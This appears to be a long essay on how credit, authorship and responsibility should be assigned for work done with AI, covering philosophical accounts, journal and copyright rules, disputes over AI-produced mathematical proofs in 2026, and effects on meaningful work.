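Cao proposes that human authorship depends on whether a person's own judgment and reasons shaped the way the work developed. It does not depend on who had the first idea, who approved the result or how many prompts the person typed, since someone can type hundreds of prompts and only react to what the system offers. A person who leaves all the drawing to the system can still shape the work by deciding on the theme, the structure and what counts as a good picture.

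The test adapts meaningful human control, an idea from the ethics of automated systems. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 version, a system is under such control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and if identifiable people understand what it can do and their own role in it. Cao thinks the requirement about reasons needs changing for creative work, because writers and artists often do not know what they want until they have seen a few attempts.

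Suppose Ewa first tells the software to make the grandmother funny. The draft is funny, but as she reads it she realizes that the old woman speaks dialect out of pride, and she has the software redo the character. Cao sets four conditions, which in this case would be:

- Ewa's reasons can form and change as the work goes on.
- She considers these changes and accepts or rejects them, instead of drifting toward whatever the software produces.
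- Her new reasons make a difference to later choices, not just to how she describes the book afterwards.
- She can reject the software's usual way of doing things and take the book in a direction it did not offer.

Cao also requires an identifiable person who understands what the AI did in the work and can answer for the key choices.

Ewa meets all of this for the grandmother. She had a reason to keep the pun but no part in thinking of it. This difference fits Cao's view that anyone who gets a share of the credit should be able to explain how her judgment shaped the decisions in question. Ewa can explain why the pun is in the book, but not how it was thought up.

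Cao gives the example of a user who asks for a picture of a cat in boots. The result matches the request, but the user may have had almost no influence on its style or other features. Cao is also wary of systems that learn their users' tastes. Such a system may pick up that a painter used to like blue without responding to her reasons for using blue in this picture. If it keeps offering what she liked before, she may also stop forming new preferences. In the study by Earp and colleagues, participants gave Robin more credit for a post written with a personalized model than for one written with a standard model. Cao's concern casts some doubt on that extra credit, since Robin's present reasons had no more effect on the personalized model's post than on the standard model's.

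Cao argues that a test based on reasons need not exclude artists who work by instinct, because a person who can only say that something is wrong still has a reason if she consistently rejects and revises things because of it.

People who invent their reasons afterwards are a harder case. Colin could study his plan and announce that he had wanted evening sessions all along. Cao would answer that Colin's reasons made no difference, since he would have received and forwarded the same plan whatever he had wanted. That seems right, but an outsider would need the drafts and chat records to check whether Colin's reasons had affected the plan. Cao concedes that articulate people may be able to defend work they hardly controlled, and that others may struggle to explain work they did control. Cao also accepts that meeting the conditions does not by itself make someone an author, and leaves open who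 owns the copyright and whether an AI system could be a co-author.

### Standing behind the words

On Cao's account, an author must be able to defend a work, respond to challenges and retract it if necessary. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that only a human can do this. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment to give reasons for it and to act as though it were true. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child does not really mean it, because he has no idea that he should now leave the house.

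Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert a claim is to become responsible for it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they produce.
3. So machines cannot assert claims, and their outputs are not testimony.

Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it. They call the problem a testimony gap because the person who vouches may have little ability to check the output.

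Sparrow and Flenady compare AI to another of Brandom's examples, a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as we can learn about the light from a photocell. A reliable machine can therefore provide good evidence without testifying to anything, so "worthless" is too strong. But Sparrow and Flenady can reply that someone had to judge the parrot reliable and is responsible if that judgment was wrong. In their view, people overlook the gap because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it.

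They also say that ChatGPT can report that red things are colored but cannot stop at a red light, which is a reason to doubt that it has the concept "red". This is less convincing about machines in general, since driverless cars stop at red lights. They would have to rely more on the claim that nobody could hold the car responsible if it failed to stop. List, who thinks that AI systems could in principle become responsible for what they do, would presumably accept that such systems could also testify.

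A person can vouch for a machine without fully explaining how it works. It may be enough that she has a record of sound judgment and has watched the machine perform reliably for a long time. The wider community decides who is entitled to vouch, and it can change its mind if its trust proves careless. But a person who has vouched does not meet her duty by answering "the machine said so." At best, that answer excuses her for making the claim, without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

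Members of the gardening club took Nadia to be vouching for what her post said. She had no grounds to vouch for it, and that was her own fault. Sparrow and Flenady worry more about people who have to answer for a machine even though they were unwilling or unable to vouch for it. If a hospital made a junior doctor sign forty machine-written reports an hour, she would be answerable for claims she had no time to read.

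### What journals require

Scientific journals want somebody to stand behind every paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, or ICMJE, publishes recommendations that tie this to credit. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must do all of the following:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting the data
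- draft the text or review it critically for important intellectual content
- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity

People who only raise money, edit the language or supervise the research group in a general way do not qualify as authors, though the authors should acknowledge them.

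ICMJE tells journals not to list chatbots as authors, on the ground that chatbots cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, took the same position in 2023. It adds that AI tools are not legal entities and so cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The European Association of Science Editors also strongly advises against AI co-authors in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), for the same reason as ICMJE. Kaebnick, Rasmussen and colleagues, a group of bioethics editors, describe accountability as the usual argument against AI authorship.

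These reasons apply however good the AI's contribution was, so a system that supplied a paper's main idea would still not be an author. A person can qualify without writing any of the text if she contributes substantially in some other way, reviews the draft, approves it and agrees to answer for it. J.L., whose paper on human effort Claude helped to write, supplied the main hypothesis, directed the research and evaluated every claim, and so seems to meet ICMJE's conditions easily.

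The same conditions could leave a paper with no eligible author. Suppose a researcher types in the name of a disease, and an AI system chooses a question, analyzes public data and writes the paper. The researcher could review it critically, approve it and promise to answer for it, but she still would not be its author under ICMJE's rules, because she would have contributed nothing substantial to the design, the data or the analysis.

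ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026. Authors must describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing belongs in the acknowledgments, and help with data or figures in the methods section. *Use of AI by Authors*, part of the new guidance, warns that hiding AI use may in some cases count as misconduct. This puts authors in an awkward position, because Schilke and Reimann found that people lose trust in those who disclose AI use.

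Editors and authors disagree about how detailed such disclosures should be. Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* reports the views of Douglas Portmore, editor-in-chief of the philosophy journal *Ethics*, who offered them as his own opinions and not yet as the journal's policy. Portmore thinks authors should put AI-generated text in quotation marks and cite the tool for any objection it suggests, so that they do not take credit for work that is not theirs. He adds that the objection probably originated with a philosopher whose work was in the training data, and that ideally the author would find and cite that person.

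Brian Weatherson replied in the comments that graduate students thank their advisers in general terms and do not put an adviser's suggested wording in quotation marks. Another commenter saw a stark difference between getting feedback and having a chatbot generate a large piece of text. A third thought Portmore's guidelines were too lenient, because replying to objections is so close to coming up with the thesis that authors should do it themselves.

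### Copyright and the human author

In copyright law, the author is the person who first gets the exclusive rights to a work. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied in 2019 to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with the US Copyright Office. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner. The Office refused because no human had created the picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal.

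The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Millett looked at what the rest of the Act assumes about authors. They can own property and sign documents. Copyright usually lasts for an author's lifetime plus 70 years, and a surviving spouse or child can inherit certain rights. Joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. None of this applies to machines, which the Act treats as tools wherever it mentions them. Millett did not require every author to have all these features. Married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law did not let them own copyrights. But she thought the Act as a whole made sense only if authors were human.

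Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors, since the Act says an employer is "considered the author" of work its employees create. Millett relied heavily on the word "considered". In her view, the employer takes over the rights to something a human first created, and the Creativity Machine's picture had no human author whose rights Thaler could take over.

Her reasons concern the purpose of copyright and have little to do with who deserves praise. She cites Supreme Court decisions under which copyright exists mainly to benefit the public and only secondarily to reward authors. She also notes that the Creativity Machine does not respond to economic incentives, so denying it copyright will not make it produce less.

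Millett did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler himself the author. Thaler had not made that argument to the Copyright Office, so he could not make it in court. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The ruling therefore stands, though the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) that the Court could still take up the human-authorship requirement in another case. In Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a legal scholar expects the requirement to have little practical effect, because most people who want a copyright can name themselves as the author, which Thaler did not do.

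Whether AI users count as authors depends on what they contributed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. The Office illustrated this by asking Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the detailed wood the Office had also requested. Gemini determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

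The Office does not think that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author. US copyright protects original expression, not hard work, and the Office compares each new prompt to another roll of the dice. Picking the best result does not make someone its author either. The law professor Daniel Gervais, whom the Office quotes, imagines going to a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finding one. Finding it would not make him the painter. By the same reasoning, Denise's skill in choosing among twenty plans may earn her some praise, but it would not make her the author of the one she chose.

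The comparison with dice fits someone who enters the same request over and over. It fits less well when someone sees what is wrong with each picture and changes the prompt to correct it, since her later pictures may follow her reasons more closely, which is the kind of control Cao looks for. The Office allows that future systems might give users enough control for their prompts to make them authors.

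Users can already get copyright in what they add. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an AI system a drawing of a face with roses, and the system made a realistic picture from it. The US Copyright Office registered the picture, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it. In an earlier case about the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office protected the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual AI-generated pictures. It also thinks that tools for changing a chosen part of an image may give users enough control for copyright, depending on how they use them.

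In China, the Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in November 2023. In *Li v. Liu*, it held that a person who had made an image with Stable Diffusion was its author, citing the person's selection of more than 150 prompts and later adjustments. The court agreed with the US Copyright Office that copyright requires a human author, but was readier to accept the user as that author. The judgment concerned a single image and does not bind other Chinese courts, so it does not mean that every prompted picture has copyright in China. Japanese guidelines from 2024 also leave the matter to individual cases, and list the number of attempts among the factors to consider.

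### Does answering for a text earn credit for it?

People who publish AI-generated text do not necessarily deserve credit for its merits, though giving it to them may seem fair because they get the blame for its mistakes. Colin could learn to explain his plan after it succeeded, but he would not deserve praise for devising it. Similarly, if Nadia studied botulism for a month after publishing her post, she could defend every sentence to a food scientist, but she still would not deserve praise for the warning.

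If she had studied before publishing, she would have deserved more credit, but only for checking. For medical advice, credit for checking may matter more than credit for the prose.

The ability to answer questions about a text works better as evidence of authorship than as a basis for granting it. People who made the decisions in a piece of work can usually say something about them, so a teacher who doubts that a student wrote an essay can reasonably ask her about it. The evidence is weaker when the student can ask an AI system to explain the essay it wrote for her.

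People can also deserve credit for work they cannot answer for. A scientist who designs an experiment and dies before anyone writes it up cannot agree to be accountable for the paper, but she still deserves credit for the design. ICMJE encourages journals to publish statements of who contributed what. Such a statement could list her as the designer, record that a chatbot wrote the first draft, and name someone else who will answer for the whole paper. But ICMJE concedes that these statements do not settle how much a person must contribute, or how good the contribution must be, to count as an author.

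## Credit and prizes for mathematics done with AI

A mathematics paper from August 2026 divides up the roles of an author in much this way. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, certain points called the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. An Anthropic employee with no training as a mathematician told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at proving it. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents.

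The paper names Claude as its author and attributes the argument to it. It credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, though "guiding" is a little generous if, as Gusev and Bernal Neira say, he left every mathematical choice to Claude. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, "take responsibility for its communication", which seems to be less than responsibility for the mathematics. A journal that followed ICMJE's rules would have refused to list Claude as an author.

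Three months later, Alpöge announced a proof of the whole hypothesis.

### Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge wrote that he had, "working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis". He posted it on his own website as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Two organizations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which ends "We congratulate him on this achievement."

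According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), several programs confirmed that each step of the proof followed from the last, and separate tools confirmed that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had to follow the argument to run these checks. Alpöge said he was still absorbing the mathematics himself. An AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable "slop". He plans to write a proper version once he can simplify the proof.

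Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a toy setting (a simplified version of the problem). He writes that he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", and that Claude "far outpaced" him after that.

Alpöge gives one example of what Claude added. Mathematicians proved long ago a version of the hypothesis for function fields, in which something like polynomials takes the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, meaning how many times a function equals zero at the same point. Multiplicity can be found by differentiating the function, but whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function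 into another, with each lift imitating multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand of them. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of moments like it.

His timeline starts on October 6 with a related result from OpenAI and ends on November 16, so the work also drew on a competitor's AI research.

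Other people disagreed about what Alpöge had done. The Association for Human Mathematics said in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could reasonably claim to be responsible for the document, or even to understand it. The mathematician Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand.

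In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026), the pen name of the mathematician Frank Calegari, asks in reply whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He borrows a comparison from Daniel Litt, in which Alpöge is like someone who found a book containing a proof in a library of every possible book and took it off the shelf. On this view, Alpöge literally discovered the proof but is not claiming traditional intellectual credit for it. When a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the wording made Alpöge sound too passive and added, "The truth is I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement."

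The library comparison can support more credit than Persiflage first gave. Nearly every book in such a library is nonsense, so most of the work of finding a worthwhile one is knowing where to look. Alpöge says he worked out roughly which shelf to search and Claude found the book.

### The Millennium Prize

Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, called Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also said that the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and announced no decision about the money. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules came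 from "a pre-AI era" and that "we haven't decided."

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which the institute approved in 2018, sets out the conditions. A solution must first appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, though the institute can relax this requirement if experts advise that the solution is probably correct. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. If the institute thinks the solution deserves further consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. Lean code on a personal website would not normally count as publication, so Alpöge's two-year wait has probably not begun.

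These rules do not use the word "understanding", though the institute said in December that the principles behind them concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". But mathematicians can also accept a theorem because several programs have checked its proof, and many seem to have accepted this one already. The institute will have to decide whether that kind of acceptance is enough.

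The institute can give the prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or give it to nobody, for example if it can't settle who deserves the credit. It must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier, and it can mention those people in the citation or recommend including them in the award. The prize is open to "any person" without certain ties to the institute, and "person" presumably excludes Claude.

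These rules could have the odd result that someone who explains a proof counts as its solver, even though someone else found it. Suppose a number theorist spends two years turning the 17 million lines into a readable 300-page proof and publishes it in a leading journal before Alpöge publishes his own version. Hers might be the first solution to meet the publication rule, and the institute could then include Alpöge only for his earlier work.

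The Nobel committee could honor AlphaFold's makers for building a system that predicts protein structures. The Clay Institute has less discretion to award its prize to Claude's makers on similar grounds, because it offered the prize for solutions, not for systems that find them.

### Navier–Stokes

The institute had faced a similar problem in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and the prize problem asks whether their solutions always stay smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite. On September 8, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved in 88 hours that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its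 rules would govern who got credit. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result as "not without controversy". Part of the argument was about earlier work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the solution a milestone but stressed that it did not come "out of a vacuum". The solution followed a strategy closely related to one that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and OpenAI's paper lists their work in its references. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to make fluids blow up using a rough, irregular force.

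Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had spent about a year working with Alpöge to extend the method to smooth forces, in a personal collaboration that used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. In August they proved blowup for two related systems of equations. They posted those proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement.

Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of this progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into Codex, its coding agent. Gusev and Bernal Neira report both accounts without trying to decide between them.

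The two statements could both be true. OpenAI's agents might never have seen Buckmaster's prompts, and the company might still have learned that people were getting close. That information would have been valuable because, by one outside estimate, such a run would cost an ordinary customer several million to about ten million dollars, and a company is more willing to spend that much on an approach that seems to be working for someone else. If this happened, Buckmaster and Alpöge would deserve some credit for showing that the approach was promising, even if the agents found every step themselves.

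Buckmaster also says that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck proposed two days before the announcement that Buckmaster write up the Navier–Stokes result as its sole author, according to Torres's summary in *No. 025* (2026). The proposal left out Alpöge because he worked at Anthropic. If this account is accurate, the proposal treated authorship as a reward that the owner of a result can hand out. Alpöge's employer has no bearing on what he contributed, and naming Buckmaster alone would also have misled readers about the agents' part.

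Better records might settle much of this dispute, so it is an epistemic gap in Veluwenkamp's sense. A proof checker cannot provide those records. Torres quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who wrote that checking a proof in Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit", because it shows only that the proof is correct.

On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the prize rule about earlier insights and imagined the money going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since their program had led to the success and the institute can't give a prize to an AI. They may well deserve a share. But if the institute gave them the whole prize only because they were the nearest eligible humans, it would misplace praise in the way Danaher feared people would misplace blame, by punishing a scapegoat because they cannot punish a robot.

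The competition continued after September. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on November 20, the same day as the Riemann proof.

### Missing citations

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper cites Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. If it had followed the same strategy without mentioning them, the obvious remedy would be to add the missing credit, whereas the argument over Buckmaster's prompts has no obvious remedy. Adding the credit would correct readers who had overestimated the agents' contribution, without reducing that contribution.

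Missing citations can also make a positive responsibility gap look larger than it is. If a proof produced with AI uses an idea that a mathematician published years earlier, and doesn't cite it, a reader may believe that a machine thought of the idea and conclude that no person deserves praise for it.

### Does a proof have to bring understanding?

Mathematicians can be dissatisfied with an AI proof even when the people whose work it builds on are properly credited. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can understand, share and learn from, and that the AI proofs have not met this standard.

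They point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without understanding the ideas that made it true. Mathematicians could then explain those ideas to each other and use them in further work. A proof also gave people a special kind of reason to believe a theorem, because a reader could in principle check it without taking anyone's word for it.

De Toffoli and Duede admit that proofs written by people usually have gaps and often contain small mistakes. The standard explanation for why these proofs still work is that someone could, in principle, rewrite them as formal proofs, with every rule and inference spelled out. Many mathematicians therefore regard formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of formal proofs from AI is a reason to reconsider that ideal, because a mathematician can now be certain that a theorem is true without any idea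 why, whereas certainty and understanding used to come together.

One can agree that mathematicians want understanding and still think that Alpöge released a proof. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and his code removes the need for that assumption, so the code is hard to call empty. People who rely on Lean have to trust software, but they can run several different checkers, and De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already have to trust each other outside their own specialties.

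A commenter on Persiflage's blog cites as a precedent the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem mathematicians accept although, he says, nobody understands the full proof. The precedent is weaker than it looks because people wrote that proof, so each part presumably had an author who understood it. When Alpöge released his code, there may have been large parts that nobody understood.

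The disagreement matters less for credit than one might expect. Whoever makes the argument intelligible can still get credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis if De Toffoli and Duede are right, and will get credit for explaining a proof that someone else found if they are wrong. The work would be equally hard and useful either way. Persiflage, who ends his post with "Now the work on RH can begin", thinks that proofs and understanding are now "two quite different things".

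People can also earn credit without being first. Alessandro Masullo has a 940-page draft of a different argument, which he developed without AI and says is far from ready. Persiflage doubts that it will succeed, but says that if Masullo can finish it on his own, people will rightly praise him.

### Results as evidence of ability

Researchers care about credit partly because their careers depend on it. A mathematician who proves a theorem usually publishes it for anyone to use. In return, other people recognize the theorem as hers, which helps her get jobs, grants and students. This recognition gives her a reason to publish her discoveries instead of keeping them secret, and it gives hiring committees evidence of what she can do.

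Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that the credit system rests on two assumptions, that a result takes a long time to produce and that its author has checked it. Neither holds when AI agents do the work, so a long list of publications may mainly show that someone could afford a lot of computing. They ask why an institution would keep paying researchers at all when it could buy computing time.

Buckmaster, whose statement Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize, cares less about the results on fluids than about what such fast work means for training students, refereeing papers and assigning credit. One possible response is to reward understanding instead of output. A conference could let each author submit only a few papers and require a video of one author explaining the work. A hiring committee could read only three of a candidate's recent papers and test how well she understands them.

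A limit of three would remove most of the reward for producing a fourth paper that nobody has read carefully. The value of testing understanding is harder to assess. Like Colin with his plan, a graduate student could study a proof that an AI system found and explain it very well. She would deserve credit for understanding the proof but not for finding it. An interviewer who asks unexpected questions would learn more than they could from a video, but still might not learn who had the idea.

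That matters less for a job than for a prize. A department hiring someone wants to know what she will do next, and her ability to understand difficult work is good evidence of that, wherever the work came from. A prize honors something a person has already done. Alpöge's case shows how much the two standards can differ. He may have taken part in the most famous proof of the century, but in November he could not have explained all of it on video.

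### Who deserves praise for the Riemann proof

Alpöge has a much stronger claim to credit, judged by contribution and effort, than the employee who asked Claude to try the problem in August. He drew on years of training in number theory to choose which ideas to combine and find the setting in which to combine them. He resembles Ruth, who knew what kind of clinic she wanted before she asked for a plan. But Ruth understood her finished plan, and he did not yet understand the whole proof, which counts against him on Bradford's account of competence. His claim is therefore strong for the approach and weaker for the details.

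Alpöge was also fortunate to have an unreleased model. Persiflage can't tell how much of Alpöge's record with AI comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing power, but thinks it must be some of both. Other Anthropic employees presumably had similar access but did not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Most of the evidence about Alpöge's part is his own description. Researchers describing their own work are tempted to claim too much, but Alpöge gives Claude most of the credit. His employer sells Claude, so his account is also good advertising, and the Association for Human Mathematics complains that AI companies use such milestones as publicity. This doesn't make his account false, and if he had wanted the fame for himself, he could have written a very different one. Records of his sessions with Claude would be better evidence than anyone's summary.

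Anthropic's claim to credit resembles that of AlphaGo's makers. Its staff deserve praise for building a system that can do mathematics at this level, and this proof is striking evidence of how good their work was. But they don't deserve separate praise for the chain of theta lifts unless one of them contributed to it.

Earlier mathematicians deserve more than the vague thanks one might owe to everybody whose writing trained a language model. Alpöge calls the new argument a descendant of Stepanov's, and Stepanov was working on a version of the same problem, so mathematicians can identify which of his ideas the proof uses and praise him for it. The Association for Human Mathematics is right that the proof builds on more than a century of human work, but so does nearly every modern theorem, and mathematicians do not usually conclude that the latest author deserves no credit.

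Claude made the largest contribution to the last part of the proof, so it would deserve most of the praise for that part if contribution were all that mattered. But effort also matters, and it is hard to attribute effort to Claude, as it was with AlphaGo. Claude wrote about 31 million tokens, or fragments of words, in its August attempt, but writing a lot of text is not a sacrifice, and it is unclear what Claude could have given up to do the work. Mathematicians can still approve of its ability without thinking that it deserves anything.

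Of everything Alpöge describes, Claude's suggestion of √X lifts is the closest to AlphaGo's move 37, because no human thought of it and it astonished an expert. But Alpöge understood the suggestion well enough to add, "And yet, what else could it be?", whereas AlphaGo's engineers lacked the skill at Go to judge move 37 themselves.

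## What lost credit does to meaningful work

Most people will never compete for a Millennium Prize, but they can still lose credit for their work to AI. Danaher and Nyholm worry about this mainly because they think achievement helps make work meaningful. If they are right, when software writes Ewa's puns, she loses some of the meaning of her work as well as the praise for it.

### From credit to meaning

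Danaher and Nyholm base their idea of meaningful work on the philosopher Susan Wolf's account of a meaningful life. Wolf thinks people's lives are meaningful if they engage in projects that they are passionate about and that are valuable from more than their own point of view. A surgeon who is bored by saving lives lacks the passion, and a man who loves counting blades of grass lacks a project with that wider value.

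On this view, a job is meaningful only if the workplace as a whole produces something valuable, the worker's own tasks are valuable, and the worker sees the value of both. Danaher and Nyholm imagine financial traders who do very similar tasks and find them equally satisfying. A trader who arranges investments in health care for developing countries can have meaningful work, but one who helps illegal arms dealers can't.

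Neither condition requires credit. A hospital porter who wheels patients to surgery does something valuable for an organization that does something valuable, and he may know it, though nobody would call each trip an achievement. To show that losing credit makes work less meaningful, Danaher and Nyholm also need to claim that achievement is itself an important source of meaning. They point out that people call Einstein's life meaningful because of his achievements, and they think a life without achievement is impoverished compared with one that has some. Many people have to look for achievement at work, because they can't afford not to work and because their jobs shape their sense of who they are.

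The argument is only that losing credit removes one source of meaning from a job. The job may have others, such as belonging to a community or mastering a skill.

Scripter reports that a 2023 paper by Parmer directly challenges the theory of meaningful work behind the argument. If the challenge succeeded, automation could still take away workers' achievements, but their loss would matter less. If the meaning of nursing came mostly from looking after people well, for example, a nurse could leave every difficult judgment to software and still have a meaningful job.

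How much meaning people get from work is also uncertain. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), a Brookings paper that reviews the theory and evidence, concludes that the relationship between work and meaning is much less clear than people suppose. It varies a great deal among today's workers and has varied over time. In a global Gallup survey that Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) cite in *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, only 15% of workers were engaged and enthusiastic about their work, so many of the others may have little meaning to lose.

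### Some gaps or a net loss?

Scripter thinks the achievement gap thesis is ambiguous. On a weak reading, automation takes away some opportunities for achievement at work. On a strong reading, it leaves people with fewer opportunities overall. He accepts the weak version but thinks Danaher and Nyholm have not established the strong one, which would require showing that automation removes more opportunities than it creates.

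Scripter describes two ways automation could create them. The first is "achievement spread", in which software takes over a lesser task and so helps less skilled people do better at a greater one. Suppose an app diagnoses cancer as well as the best specialists do. A few doctors in New York and Boston lose their advantage, but a doctor in rural West Virginia can now save patients she would have lost. Scripter admits that losing the skill of diagnosis is a real loss. But diagnosis matters mainly as a means to healing, and few people would celebrate a doctor's brilliant diagnoses if all her patients died soon afterwards.

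A doctor who uses such an app may still deserve credit for the cure, because hard work such as surgery remains after the diagnosis. Scripter contrasts this with an imagined case in which a woman can heal any illness by touching the patient, and a company sells the same power to everybody. He accepts that these cures would be too easy to count as achievements. He expects achievement spread to be typical where the remaining work is challenging and one person's success takes nothing away from another's.

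How much credit people can take depends on that remaining work. If the doctor in West Virginia operates on the tumor that the app found, she has done something difficult and can take credit for it. If the app also chooses a drug and she only signs the prescription, she is more like Colin forwarding his plan. More patients recover in both cases, but the doctor achieves less in the second. Scripter limits his reply to the near and middle term, and it gets weaker with each difficult task that software takes over.

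The second way is an "achievement swap", in which software frees people's time for tasks that offer other achievements. An economist told Scripter that statistical work 30 or 40 years ago involved many difficult calculations. Software now does most of them, so economists spend far more time on the conceptual side of modeling, which is also difficult but more enjoyable. Scripter also gives the example of bank tellers, who could spend more time advising customers once cash machines handed out the money.

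Swapping one task for another can also have drawbacks. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe research by Waardenburg on an organization that automated its simplest customer service tasks. Employees found more meaning in giving emotional support, but they missed the simple tasks, which had given them a breather. A teller who gives financial advice all day might also miss counting banknotes.

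Scripter considers it an empirical question whether spread and swaps will outweigh the gaps, and he does not try to show that they will. But even a favorable total could hide serious losses. As he summarizes Karlan's view, AI may undercut achievement in particular places by displacing workers, and people who are already disadvantaged may suffer most. If a thousand rural doctors save more patients while fifty translators lose their jobs, there may be more achievements overall, but none of them belong to a translator who now packs boxes. The losses do not always fall on the disadvantaged, though. In the cancer example, the rural doctors gain and the elite specialists lose their advantage.

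Automation might also take away the point of trying. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, whom Scripter discusses, call this a "striving gap". They argue that if machines did all work, people could no longer rationally intend to produce valuable results. Suppose software could turn any Polish novel into excellent English in a morning. Ewa could still spend eight months translating one, but giving English readers a book they would otherwise lack would no longer be a sensible reason to do it.

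If Knell and Rüther are right, the idea that meaning comes from trying rather than succeeding offers no comfort. But their argument applies to full automation. In her supervisory job, Ewa can still sensibly try to make the book better. Even under full automation, she might translate a novel because she enjoys translating or wants to offer her own reading.

### Taking orders from software

Danaher and Nyholm think warehouse workers lose achievements when an algorithm plans their routes. Scripter replies that the hard part of the job remains, because workers still have to find and move goods quickly for hours. Some warehouses hold "power hour" contests. Bradford's theory does not require an achievement to have a valuable product, so a very fast shift could count as one.

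Yet the job may still be a bad one. In a study by Delfanti that Scripter quotes, an Amazon worker said that the scanner tells you where to go and what to pick, and that eight hours can feel like 24 "because you are in a limbo". Managers can track each worker's productivity through the scanner, and workers fear losing their jobs if they fall behind.

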